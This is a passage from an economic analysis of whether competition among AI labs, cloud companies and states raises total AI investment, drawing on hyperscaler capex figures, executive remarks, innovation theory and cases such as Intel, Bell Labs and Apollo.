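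Rungcharoenkitkul presents this excess as a danger, because specialized AI hardware would sell at a heavy loss in a bust, and larger booms end in deeper busts. But the same result supports the mobilization view. In the model, rivalry leads firms to invest more than they would if they considered the whole industry's returns. Investors have reason to worry about the extra spending, but it still pays for data centers, which can train models even if they never earn back their cost.

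The figure of 1.5 does not measure how much rivalry has added, though, because a single developer would not necessarily choose the efficient level. It might build less to keep prices high or to avoid making its existing products obsolete, or it might build more to discourage new competitors. Gilbert's survey concludes that economic theory has no general answer to whether competition increases innovation.

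Suppose rivals spend $600 billion in a year and the efficient level is $400 billion, a ratio of 1.5. If a monopolist with no fear of new competitors would have spent $250 billion, rivalry has added $350 billion. If a leader worried about new competitors would have spent $550 billion, rivalry has added only $50 billion. The ratio is 1.5 in both cases. It would measure the effect of rivalry exactly only if the single developer could collect all of the technology's returns, had no fear of new competitors and invested purely to maximize those returns.

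A more basic limitation is that the model assumes AI companies are in a contest, so it can't be used as evidence that the contest drives their spending. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, explain the same boom by expected profits. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capex in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are about double that. Wachter and Wachter argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match, and infer from the spending how large a productivity boom the firms must be expecting. A company with no rivals could have the same expectations and build just as much.

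## Whether rivalry or customer demand drives company spending

A cloud company might build a data center because its customers want more capacity than it has, or because it fears that a rival will build one first. Without rivals, it might still build for the first reason but not for the second. The mobilization view can therefore be right only if some of today's spending comes from fear of rivals, or from customer demand that competition has created.

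### Spending since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The table shows capex at the four largest hyperscalers from 2022 on, in billions of dollars. Wachter and Wachter compiled the figures up to 2025 from company filings, and Fitzgerald collected the companies' October 2026 guidance.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 |
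| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Total | 150 | 141 | 219 | 360 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's figures up to 2025 cover years ending in June, so they miss some of its recent growth. The Financial Times put the four companies' 2025 total at $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). By that count, spending would grow 75 to 80 percent this year under the companies' guidance, rather than double.

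Fitzgerald's total of over $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026 agrees with the companies' own reports. Amazon spent $78.7 billion including finance leases, Meta spent $34.9 billion, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), and Microsoft spent $45.2 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). The total was 84 percent higher than a year earlier. Spending more than doubled at Amazon and Alphabet and rose 80 percent at Meta, but only about 30 percent at Microsoft.

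Capex fell by 6 percent in 2023, when it should have jumped if ChatGPT had set off an immediate race to build. Amazon, whose capex includes warehouses, accounts for most of the fall, but the other three together spent only $2 billion more than in 2022. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) still dates the start of the AI infrastructure race to 2023. The race could have started that year without raising total investment if the companies first paid for AI by cutting other projects.

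The delay doesn't rule out rivalry, because companies need time to find sites and order chips. But the timing can't show whether rivalry or customer demand drove the spending, because Google's managers learned from ChatGPT's launch both that they had a dangerous rival and that the public wanted this kind of product.

The Chinese lab DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 might seem to offer a better test. The model came close to the best American ones and had apparently cost far less to train. Nvidia's shares plunged as investors worried that AI would need fewer chips. If hyperscalers had been building for a fixed amount of demand, they could have cut back, but the four companies spent 64 percent more in 2025 than in 2024.

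Fear of a new rival could explain that increase, but so could expected growth in customer demand. *AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026) describes the hyperscalers' argument that cheaper AI will lead customers to use so much more of it that total computing rises. Capex had also grown 55 percent the year before, so DeepSeek may have changed little.

Apple and Meta make a more useful comparison, because neither company's main business is renting out servers. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* finds no large step-up in AI spending at Apple, so fear of being left behind evidently doesn't force every technology company to build. But Meta has raised its capital spending almost as fast as the cloud companies have. It told investors in October that its Muse model is very expensive to run and will become profitable only once costs fall and the new business reaches scale. Meta is building well ahead of paying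 customers, which looks more like rivalry than demand, though it could also simply expect large profits.

### Who pays for the labs

AI labs have also raised enormous sums, often from their own suppliers. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank would invest $110 billion in it. xAI had raised $20 billion the month before from investors including Nvidia, and then merged with SpaceX. Anthropic has raised more than $146 billion in two rounds this year.

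Several investors back more than one lab. Amazon holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and recorded a gain of $53.4 billion, mostly on Anthropic, in its second-quarter results (Amazon, 2026). Alphabet develops its own models and also owns part of SpaceX.

These overlapping stakes show that investors will fund several labs at once, but they are poor evidence that rivalry attracts capital. An investor who owns 10 percent of each of two labs gains nothing when one takes $1 billion of sales from the other. Someone who funds both labs probably expects the whole market to grow, doesn't know which lab will win, or wants both as customers. Amazon clearly wants both OpenAI and Anthropic as customers. According to Wachter and Wachter, OpenAI has committed to using 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, and Anthropic has committed to using 5 gigawatts.

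Hyperscalers now raise outside money themselves. Gerut reports that Alphabet sold $84.8 billion of shares in June 2026 to pay for AI infrastructure, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway. That capital would otherwise have gone elsewhere, as the mobilization view predicts. It is unclear whether Alphabet wanted the money because of its rivals or its customers.

### What executives say

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting." According to Dubach, Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that an AI bubble was "definitely" possible. Zuckerberg also said that month that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the bigger risk.

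These remarks may describe a race, though Pichai's doesn't mention rivals. A monopolist would also worry more about underinvesting than overinvesting if it expected demand to soar and knew that a data center takes years to build.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said in October 2025, "We know we're behind. We do need to spend." Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports this as a comment on Microsoft's shortage of capacity. The company was behind on customers' orders, though out of context the quote sounds as if it was chasing its competitors.

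A year later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave both reasons. He expected cloud sales to grow more than 40 percent a year and said Amazon had to invest to keep its lead, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese report on Amazon's October call with investors. Jassy also predicted that six to eight comparable frontier models would exist within two or three years and that most companies would use several. He doesn't seem to expect one lab to take the whole market, and fear of that outcome should drive the most intense racing.

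Executives also have reasons to slant what they say. Shareholders who dislike heavy spending are easier to reassure by citing customer demand than fear of rivals. Announcing a huge budget might also discourage a competitor. Even an honest executive can only guess what the company would have spent without rivals.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that if the company bought enough compute for $1 trillion of revenue and earned only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. His remark is more informative because it concerns a limit on spending, and it implies that even a lab in the middle of the race has to fit its purchases to the sales it expects. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) takes a similar middle position on the hyperscalers, calling their capex partly defensive.

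### Sales, orders and shortages

Cloud sales are the best evidence that demand is driving the spending. The table compares each company's growth in cloud revenue with its growth in total capex over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

| | Cloud revenue in the quarter | Growth in cloud revenue | Growth in capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $46.0 billion | 39% | 118% |
| Microsoft (Azure) | $33.2 billion | 48% | 30% |
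| Alphabet | $30.7 billion | 103% | 114% |

Amazon's capex rose three times as fast as its cloud revenue. Customer demand alone can have this effect when growth speeds up. Suppose a cloud company has 100 units of capacity and its sales grow 20 percent a year, so it needs 20 new units. If growth rises to 40 percent, it needs 40, and its spending on expansion doubles. Equipment also wears out quickly, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that a permanent rise in demand for computing means a lasting rise in replacement spending.

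Customer demand does less to explain why some companies raised capex more than others. Amazon's cloud business grew the most slowly of the three, yet Amazon raised its capex the most, as a company worried about losing its lead might do. But three companies in one quarter are weak evidence, and Microsoft, whose capex came in below its forecast of over $50 billion, would have spent more if its suppliers had delivered on time.

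Order backlogs, or signed contracts for services a company has yet to deliver, have grown even faster than sales. Google Cloud's was $155 billion in September 2025, according to investingLive's *Alphabet posted better-than-expected Q3 earnings and revenue* (2025). Tom's Hardware put it at $460 billion by the following spring. Amazon's cloud backlog reached $578 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

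Microsoft has also been short of capacity for much longer than it expected. In July 2025 it expected the shortage to ease within its fiscal year, but by October it no longer did, even though it planned to increase its AI capacity by 80 percent that year. In spring 2026 Hood expected the shortage to last at least until the end of the year, and in October she said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon's Jassy said the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or over 2 million a year, and that customers take up the capacity almost as fast (D'Innocenzio 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). If companies had built mainly out of fear, some of this capacity would probably be idle by now.

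Profit margins are also consistent with customer demand driving the spending. Competition for market share should lower prices and margins, but in its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported cloud operating income equal to 39 percent of cloud sales, up from about 35 percent a year earlier. Google Cloud's margin also rose. These margins may overstate profitability, because companies spread the cost of a server over several years and have only just begun to count the cost of much of their new equipment.

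Some of the demand comes from outside the AI industry. Large American companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock, the Amazon service that sells access to many developers' models, as they did a year earlier. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of customers paying for Microsoft's Copilot assistant by usage grew more than 75 percent in a single quarter.

Backlogs are imperfect evidence of demand because AI labs are among the biggest customers. Most of the roughly $630 billion Anthropic owes in compute contracts is due to companies that report the money as orders. If Anthropic signs a contract to avoid falling behind OpenAI, the cloud company records an order that was caused by rivalry. An analyst asked Hood in October 2025 how far Microsoft's backlog depended on a few customers. She replied that it covered many products and customers of all sizes, according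 to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. Her answer leaves open how much of the backlog came from labs.

If labs take about a third of newly added compute, as Dwarkesh Patel assumed, racing between labs can directly explain only about a third of the new capacity. For rivalry to explain more than that, the cloud companies would also have to be racing each other.

A shortage also depends on the price. Suppose a company has 100 units of capacity and customers want 130 at the current price. It could end the shortage by raising the price until they want only 100. A company with close rivals may hesitate to do this, because customers who leave might not come back. A monopolist could raise its price instead of adding capacity.

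Microsoft's capacity shortage may be partly its own choice. Satya Nadella said in 2025 that the company had turned some business away and had to fund its own research and models, because these would set it apart in the long run. Microsoft can't rent customers the capacity it keeps for competing with other labs.

### Inferring expectations from investment

Wachter and Wachter infer expected productivity from companies' spending rather than from what executives say. They assume companies invest until one more data center would only just pay for itself.

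The calculation covers the four hyperscalers and Oracle, a smaller cloud company. They spent $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of their equipment wears out each year and the 2022 spending only replaced it, they had $620 billion of equipment. When productivity rises by some multiple *m*, the amount of equipment worth owning rises by the same multiple. The companies buy the extra equipment in the first year and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three. Total investment over four years is then

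*I* = *K*(1.75*m* − 0.75)

where *K* is the original $620 billion. With actual and projected investment of $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027, *m* comes to about 2.7. Nearly half of that investment is an estimate for 2027, which the companies have not officially confirmed.

In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter describes the companies as catching up with a productivity boom that has essentially already happened. She gives 5 percent as a typical productivity increase. Under the formula, an increase of that size would justify only about $670 billion of investment over the four years, so expectations of a typical increase can't explain the investment boom.

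But the method measures what managers expect to earn, regardless of why they expect it. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the investment could reflect a bubble, or a race in which the companies' expected market shares add up to more than the whole market. In either case, 2.7 is too high. They also point out that companies protecting a monopoly would invest less than the technology justifies, which would make 2.7 too low.

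The BIS estimates from the previous section indicate how much a race could matter. If rivalry has pushed investment to 1.5 times the justified level, a productivity gain of only 1.9 times would explain the rest of the spending. If it has pushed investment to three times that level, a gain of only 1.2 times would. Rivalry could explain all the spending without any productivity gain only if it had raised investment to four times the justified level, which is more than even the higher BIS estimate. So unless the boom is largely a bubble, companies probably do expect AI to make their equipment much more valuable, though rivalry could still account for a large part of their spending.

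Wachter and Wachter also repeat the calculation for each company separately, as if each expected to be the only survivor. The gains, shown in the first column of the table, are still large. As a simple check on what they mean, the second column shows how many times larger each company would become if it took over the business of all five, using 2022 capex as a rough measure of size.

| | Productivity gain that would justify its investment | Growth from taking over all five businesses |
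|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2.0 times | 2.4 times |
| Meta | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Alphabet | 3.1 times | 5 times |
| Microsoft | 3.6 times | 6.5 times |
| Oracle | 6.1 times | 31 times |

In every case the second number is larger, so a company that expected to take over its rivals' business could justify all its investment without any gain in productivity. No company can realistically expect that much, since a cloud rival won't take Amazon's warehouses or Meta's social networks. But a company that expects to win some of its rivals' customers needs a smaller productivity gain than the one in the first column, and no one can tell from investment data how much smaller.

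### When rivalry creates the demand

Rivalry and demand overlap as causes of spending, because competition gives customers better models and lower prices. According to Dubach, the price of using a model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3 fell from around $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) when GPT-3 came out in 2020 to about $0.07 by early 2026. A monopolist would have benefited from the same improvements in chips and software, but it could have kept more of the savings as profit.

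Suppose a lone developer charges $10 per unit of AI use and sells 10 units. Competition cuts the price to $5, and customers buy 30 units. Total sales rise from $100 to $150, and the industry needs three times the compute. Cloud executives could truthfully say that they were building to meet customer orders, yet two thirds of those orders would not exist without competition. If customers bought only 15 units at the lower price, sales would fall to $75. The industry would still need more compute than before, but would have less money to pay for it.

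The mobilization view doesn't depend on whether rivalry raises spending directly or by creating demand, but the difference matters when measuring the effect. If rivalry raised spending by 20 percent through fear and by another 30 percent through extra demand, a study that compared companies with equally strong demand would find only the 20 percent.

Demand can also create rivalry. When a lab's sales grow quickly, investors become more willing to fund a challenger. The number of labs and the amount of spending then rise together, even if neither causes the other. A study that didn't account for this would overstate rivalry's effect on spending.

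### Evidence that could separate them

The obvious test is whether a company spends more after its rivals do. Bustamante and Frésard (2021), in *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?*, studied other industries and found that American companies tend to invest more when others in the same product market do. They explain this mainly by learning, since managers who are unsure about demand treat a competitor's investment as a clue. Amazon might similarly read a large Microsoft budget as a sign of strong demand rather than a threat.

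Hyperscalers' budgets would move together even if the companies never watched each other, because they hear the same news about AI and buy from the same suppliers. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its spring budget to higher prices for memory and other components, and Meta raised its budget partly for the same reason.

A change that affects one company for reasons unrelated to demand would be more informative. Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. If Amazon and Alphabet build mainly to match Microsoft, they should slow down after delays like this. If they build more, they may be serving customers whom Microsoft had to turn away, or trying to win those customers for good. One cut of this size is too small to reveal much, and the companies reported within days of one another, but longer delays would make a reasonable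 test.

Cloud companies could settle part of the question by publishing how much of their backlog comes from frontier labs and how much of their own capacity goes to developing models. Their internal forecasts would be more useful, because they could show whether a planned data center would earn a good return even if rivals built nothing. If so, customer demand is enough to justify it, but rivalry is driving the spending if the data center is worth building only because customers would otherwise leave for a competitor.

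## How much a single dominant developer would have spent

No AI company has operated without rivals. Even a company's internal forecasts couldn't show what it would have done if it had never had any, because it would have charged different prices and had profits from existing products to protect. But economists have argued about monopoly and innovation since the 1940s, and other industries offer some evidence.

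### Profits a monopolist would replace

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a firm in a competitive market. Gilbert explains that this is because the monopolist already earns profits from the old technology. A new product takes sales from the old one, so the monopolist gains only the difference in profit. Economists call this the replacement effect.

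Suppose a lone AI developer earns $40 billion a year from its current model. A better model would earn $60 billion a year, but developing it would cost $30 billion a year. The developer would pay $30 billion to gain $20 billion, so it would keep the old model. A newcomer with no old model would pay $30 billion to gain $60 billion, so it would develop the better model.

The replacement effect is weak for a young company that sells only AI, since it has few profits to lose. It is stronger for a search company, because people who ask a chatbot may stop clicking on search advertisements. The effect also grows with a company's profits, so a lone developer might invest heavily at first and then slow down once its models earned a lot.

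Arrow assumed that an inventor can stop everyone else from copying. Gilbert's survey finds that competition generally gives firms more reason to innovate when inventors have such exclusive rights, and less when they don't.

### Returns a monopolist would keep

Joseph Schumpeter thought that large firms with market power did much of the innovating. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, quotes his remark that the trail of progress leads "precisely to the doors of the large concerns." A monopolist can charge customers for much of the value of its research, whereas competing firms have to pass more of that value on to customers through lower prices.

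Suppose a better model would cost $25 billion a year to develop and give customers $60 billion a year of value. A lone developer might charge them $45 billion and make a profit of $20 billion. If two labs both developed the model, a price war might leave each with $10 billion of sales and a loss of $15 billion.

Gilbert points out that a second firm will stay out of the market if it foresees such a price war, which gives the first firm a monopoly anyway. AI labs haven't stayed out. They may expect their models to remain different enough to avoid a price war, or to pull ahead of their rivals.

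A monopolist can also profit by selling its old and new products side by side. *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that this can reverse Arrow's result. If the new product is better than the old, a monopolist that would sell both has more reason to innovate than a newcomer that would have to compete against the old one. AI developers already sell cheap models alongside their best ones, and a lone developer could set both prices so that the cheap model didn't undercut the expensive one.

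In *Power Couple?*, competition lowers AI developers' returns, but if demand is strong enough, both competitors still earn enough to keep pushing toward the frontier. A lone developer's greater ability to pay for large models might therefore matter less in a boom than in an ordinary market.

### Spending to keep challengers out

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist may spend heavily just to keep a challenger out. In their model, whichever firm spends more on research gets the patent on a new technology.

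Suppose a leader earns $50 billion a year and a patent on a new technology would add nothing to its profits. If a challenger got the patent, price competition would leave the challenger with $20 billion a year and the leader with $15 billion. The challenger would spend at most $20 billion a year to win the patent. The leader would spend up to $35 billion a year, the profit it would lose if the challenger won, so it could spend just over $20 billion and keep its monopoly, whereas without the challenger it would have spent nothing.

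This is a good reason to expect a threatened leader to spend almost as much as a group of rivals. But Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objects that the result holds only if firms cannot sell patents. If they can, a challenger that is better at research wins the patent race. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) note that the leader in the original model may neither use nor license the patents it wins. An AI leader might buy chips or hire researchers mainly to keep them from others, which would raise spending without advancing AI much.

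Gilbert also describes a model by Jennifer Reinganum in which spending more improves a firm's chances but doesn't guarantee success. If the invention would make the old technology worthless, the leader invests less than the challenger, because of the replacement effect. If the old technology would remain a close substitute, the leader can invest more than twice as much as the challenger.

A leader in AI might therefore spend more to block a series of modest improvements than to speed up a breakthrough. Labs release new models every few months, and older ones remain useful for many tasks, which fits the case where the leader spends heavily. If the leader expected the next model to replace all earlier ones, its profits from existing models would give it a reason to wait.

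### Competition and patents in Britain

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues used data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 British firms in 17 industries. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited. They measured competition by profit margins after the cost of capital, treating industries with thinner margins as more competitive.

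Patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell. The peak was close to the median industry, where margins were about 5 percent of sales. The estimates imply that an industry with margins of 10 percent would produce just over a third fewer citation-weighted patents than one at the peak, and an industry with margins of 1 percent just under a third fewer.

Innovation can also change how competitive an industry is, since a firm with a successful invention may earn higher margins. Aghion and colleagues therefore used changes in competition caused by government policy, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatizations and the European single market, and still found an inverted U relationship between competition and innovation.

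They attribute the rise to firms that are level with one another, which earn little under competition unless they get ahead, and so innovate to escape it. They attribute the fall to firms that are behind, which have less reason to catch up if they will earn little when they do. The leading AI labs are nearly level, so on this theory more competition should make them innovate more.

Aghion and colleagues based their curve on patents, which aren't investment. When they used research spending instead, they found the same shape, but the result wasn't statistically significant. They had much less data, because British firms didn't have to report research spending before 1990. The margins they studied were also very different from those in AI infrastructure. Their curve peaks at a margin of 5 percent, while Amazon's cloud margin is 39 percent, though that figure doesn't deduct the cost of capital.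 Extending the curve that far would suggest that cloud companies need more competition, but it would be a guess.

### Intel without AMD

Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, come closer to the question by estimating what an industry would have invested without one of its two main firms. Intel and AMD sold 95 percent of personal computer processors between 1993 and 2004. Goettler and Gordon modeled the two firms choosing prices and research budgets while customers decide when to upgrade. They adjusted the model until its prices, market shares and rate of innovation were close to the real ones, then simulated a world in which AMD had never existed.

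| | Industry investment per quarter | Improvement in the best chips |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | $830 million | |
| Intel alone | $1,672 million | 4 percent faster |
| Planner maximizing total benefits | $6,672 million | 45 percent faster |

This result counts against the mobilization view, because competition halved total investment and slightly slowed innovation. When Goettler and Gordon replaced AMD with a stronger rival, a copy of Intel, chips improved 16 percent more slowly than with the real AMD, because fierce price competition reduced the returns to research.

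A lone Intel would invest so much because computer chips last a long time. In 2004, 82 percent of computer purchases were replacements, so even without AMD, Intel would have to offer customers something better than the chips they already owned to make another sale. It could also charge about 50 percent more for its chips, which would make the research more profitable.

AI companies mostly rent out their models, so a lone developer could keep earning money from customers who are happy with last year's model without improving it. Goettler and Gordon's simulations suggest that the need to sell upgrades affects how much a monopolist innovates. When they assumed that more customers arrived without a recent chip, a lone Intel innovated less and competing firms innovated more. Competition produced faster innovation than monopoly if the number of new customers grew quickly enough, and AI has been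 gaining customers very quickly.

Competition also led to more investment than monopoly when customers cared a lot about quality and little about price. Many businesses that buy the best AI models may fit that description, though others choose the cheapest model that works.

The monopolist innovated faster than two equal firms that could easily learn from each other. When the two firms could learn nothing from each other, one eventually gave up and the other reduced its effort. At an intermediate level, 40 percent of the estimated amount of learning, the two firms innovated 11 percent faster than the monopolist. Information leaking between AI labs could therefore strengthen or weaken the effect of rivalry, depending on how much leaks.

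When Goettler and Gordon assumed that chips wore out faster, innovation fell more with two firms than with one, so monopolists may innovate more even when products don't last. Open-weight models, which customers can download and keep, could also put pressure on a lone AI developer, as old chips did on Intel.

The size of Intel's response is even harder to apply to AI than its direction. If a lone AI developer spent twice as much as the four largest hyperscalers, it would spend nearly $1.5 trillion in 2026, or about 5 percent of US GDP. Few investors would lend on that scale to a company with no competitor forcing it to hurry. In the simulation, a single firm invested twice as much as two firms that learned from each other spent together, but its chips improved only 4 percent faster.

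### Bell Labs and Google before ChatGPT

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly until 1984, and Bell Labs was its research arm. In the late 1960s Bell Labs employed about 15,000 people, including some 1,200 with doctorates. In 1974 AT&T spent more than $500 million on civilian research and development there, about 2 percent of its revenue. Bell researchers invented the transistor in 1947 without pressure from a rival telephone company.

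AT&T was slower to bring inventions to market. The Bell engineer Clarence Hickman built a telephone answering machine in the 1930s, but managers shelved it because they feared people would use the telephone less if their calls could be recorded. Bell engineers proposed a cellular network in 1947, but the first commercial one in the United States didn't open until 1983. Regulators were slow to release the radio frequencies, so AT&T wasn't mainly to blame for that delay.

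Bell Labs shows that a secure monopoly can fund ambitious research for decades. It is weaker evidence of how much a lone AI developer would spend, because regulators let AT&T recover research costs through telephone bills. Frontier AI also needs far more money for data centers than for researchers' salaries, and a company that didn't release its chatbot would have little reason to build data centers to serve the public.

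Google is a closer comparison. In 2021 its parent, Alphabet, spent $31.6 billion on research and development of all kinds and $24.6 billion on capital expenditure. Capital expenditure had grown less than 5 percent in two years, while revenue had grown almost 60 percent. Alphabet could have built much more with the money it spent buying back its own shares that year, which was about $50 billion. By 2026 it was selling shares instead to pay for AI infrastructure.

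Google had also kept its chatbots from the public. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in 2017. The company described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a successor called LaMDA in May 2021, but didn't release either widely. Two of the chatbots' main developers left in 2021 and founded a rival, Character.AI. Google released its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out.

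Executives said wrong answers could damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. A chatbot might also have harmed Google's very profitable search business, and under Arrow's argument that risk would have weakened its incentive to release one. Both reasons probably played a part, and both would apply to many dominant companies.

Google wasn't really a lone developer, though. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, and Microsoft and Meta had large AI laboratories. Also, nobody knew how many people would want a chatbot. If Google had released one in 2025 and found the same enormous demand, it might have built data centers quickly even without a rival. Google's history is good evidence that a dominant company would have started later, but weaker evidence that it would have spent less in the end.

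### One pooled project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organization Forethought, considers what would happen if Western AI development merged into a single project. Combining the labs' compute would speed up development. But Forethought also expects a single project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less innovative, and reaches no firm conclusion about the overall effect on speed.

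A single project would also have less reason to sell good products early and cheaply. Forethought worries that this would leave the rest of the world with less access to AI. It would also affect investment, because a project with fewer customers would have less revenue to spend on compute and would depend more on taxpayers.

Forethought also gives a condition for a second project to enter the market: revenue has to be more than double the cost of development. Suppose AGI would bring in $500 billion and cost $200 billion to develop. Two projects could split the revenue and each make a $50 billion profit, so total spending would be $400 billion instead of $200 billion. If AGI would bring in only $300 billion, both projects would lose money. Rivalry can therefore add the most spending when AI's revenue is high relative to its development cost, provided that a single project wouldn't use its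 larger profits to build more.

Pooling can also change how much each company wants to invest. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (Tong and Manea, 2026) models two firms whose technology improves with use, such as robots that collect data as they work. Each firm decides how many machines to deploy now and how many to add later, and the firms either share their data or keep it to themselves.

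Suppose each firm deploys 100 robots. If the data from 100 robots raises productivity by 20 percent and the data from 200 raises it by 38 percent, sharing data makes every robot more valuable, and both firms deploy more of them early on. If the data from 200 robots raises productivity by only 21 percent, each firm can get almost the whole benefit from its rival's robots, so it has less reason to deploy its own, and sharing reduces early investment.

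In Tong and Manea's model, firms that share data still invest less than a joint owner would, because each ignores the benefit to the other. That favors a merged project over an alliance of separate labs, but the result assumes fixed prices. When the firms compete for customers, sharing data leads both to produce more, which lowers prices and may make them refuse to share.

The budget of a pooled project would also depend on politics. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, imagine a US project that receives the same share of GDP as NASA did at the peak of the Apollo program, or $244 billion a year. They estimate that it would put the largest training runs about two years ahead of schedule, and that merging existing compute under one organization would by itself put them about one year ahead.

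Private companies have since spent far more. The four largest hyperscalers expect to spend about three times as much in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates total AI capex at close to $1 trillion a year. The government would have to spend about 2.4 percent of GDP to match the hyperscalers alone. By this measure, the current race has drawn much more money than a very ambitious national project would have.

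The comparison changes if it covers only frontier AI. If about a third of new compute goes to the leading labs, as Dwarkesh Patel assumed, they account for roughly $240 billion to $330 billion of this year's spending. The labs also use much of that compute to serve customers. A $244 billion project devoted entirely to developing better models could therefore spend more on that work than all the labs combined do now. However, Berg and Ho assume ample political support, and a legislature could just as easily approve a tenth of the $244 billion.

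A project that several governments ran together, an idea Forethought examines in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), would need even more agreement. In *IV. The Project*, from *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected the US government to start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether it needed its own AGI project. In late 2026 the leading labs are still separate companies, so nobody knows what budget a government would approve.

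### Which alternative matters most

The mobilization view is strongest if the alternative to a race is a secure monopolist with an older business to protect. Such a company could wait, as Google did, and moving quickly would reduce its existing profits. The Intel study is the best reason to doubt this, but its result depends partly on customers owning chips that last for years.

The mobilization view is weakest if the alternative is a leader with challengers close behind. That leader would have many of the same reasons to hurry as today's labs, and higher profits to invest. Leaks between labs also make this the more realistic alternative. A pooled project's spending could fall anywhere in between, or it could spend more on the frontier than rivals do.

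AI labs have some of the information needed to narrow this range. When a lab releases a new model, it can see how much of the revenue comes from customers who were already paying for its previous one. Suppose a new model brings in $30 billion, $24 billion of it from existing customers. In a race, the lab might have lost those customers to a competitor without the new model, so the whole $30 billion is a reason to invest. A secure monopolist would have kept the $24 billion anyway, so it would invest only for the other $6 billion, plus whatever it could add by raising prices. If most of the revenue came from new customers instead, a monopolist would have nearly as much reason to invest as a lab with competitors.

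It would also help to know how long a leading lab stays ahead before others match its models. A lead of several years would make the secure monopolist a more realistic alternative, while a lead of a few months would make the threatened leader more realistic.

A merger between two leading labs would be a more direct test. If the merged company ordered much less compute than the two had planned separately, and its competitors didn't order more, rivalry probably explains the difference. Antitrust regulators could ask for both sets of plans when they reviewed the deal. They would have to separate cuts that only removed duplicate work from cuts that scaled back what the labs had hoped to do, since a merged lab might need only one training run where the two had planned one each.

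## Whether rivalry between states adds resources or removes them

A government that fears falling behind another country in AI may increase the total resources going into AI by spending public money or making it easier for companies to build. It may also reduce that total by trying to slow its rival down, for example by cutting off its supply of chips.

### One project against a foreign rival

The United States has twice paid for a huge technology project largely because it feared a foreign rival. It began the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because Germany might have built one first. The project cost about $2 billion at the time, and spending peaked in 1944 at around 0.4 percent of GDP. Apollo was a response to Soviet successes in space and cost about $25 billion between 1960 and 1973. NASA's whole budget peaked in 1966 at 0.7 to 0.8 percent of GDP, and Apollo took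 at least half of it.

Neither project had a competitor at home. Companies competed for NASA's contracts, but they didn't race one another to the Moon. Rivalry between states can evidently raise a lot of money without rivalry between firms. This counts against the mobilization view, because some of the money that labs seem to attract by competing with one another might have been invested anyway to keep the United States ahead of China.

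A single project can also pursue several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project enriched uranium on an industrial scale by three methods and made plutonium as well.

But both projects were small next to the AI boom. As a share of US GDP, the capex that the four largest hyperscalers expect this year is roughly three times NASA's peak and six times the Manhattan Project's. Judging by these two cases, government spending driven by fear of another country could have replaced only part of today's private spending. A frightened government could spend much more, since the Second World War took more than a third of US GDP at its peak. In peacetime, support is harder to sustain, and NASA's budget was falling before the first Moon landing.

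### How talk of a race turns into money

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the national security think tank CNAS, contrasts AI with nuclear technology, which the US government developed first and opened to private power companies a decade later. Private companies have led AI from its early stages, and the government influences their spending mostly through permits, purchases and export rules.

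In July 2025 the White House released an AI strategy called *Winning the Race*. The same day, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centers whose backers had committed at least $500 million or that would need more than 100 megawatts of new power. The order also called for financial support, such as loans, grants or purchase agreements, but set no budget for it. Faster permits don't add money by themselves, but they let companies spend their money sooner, which can still speed up AI development.

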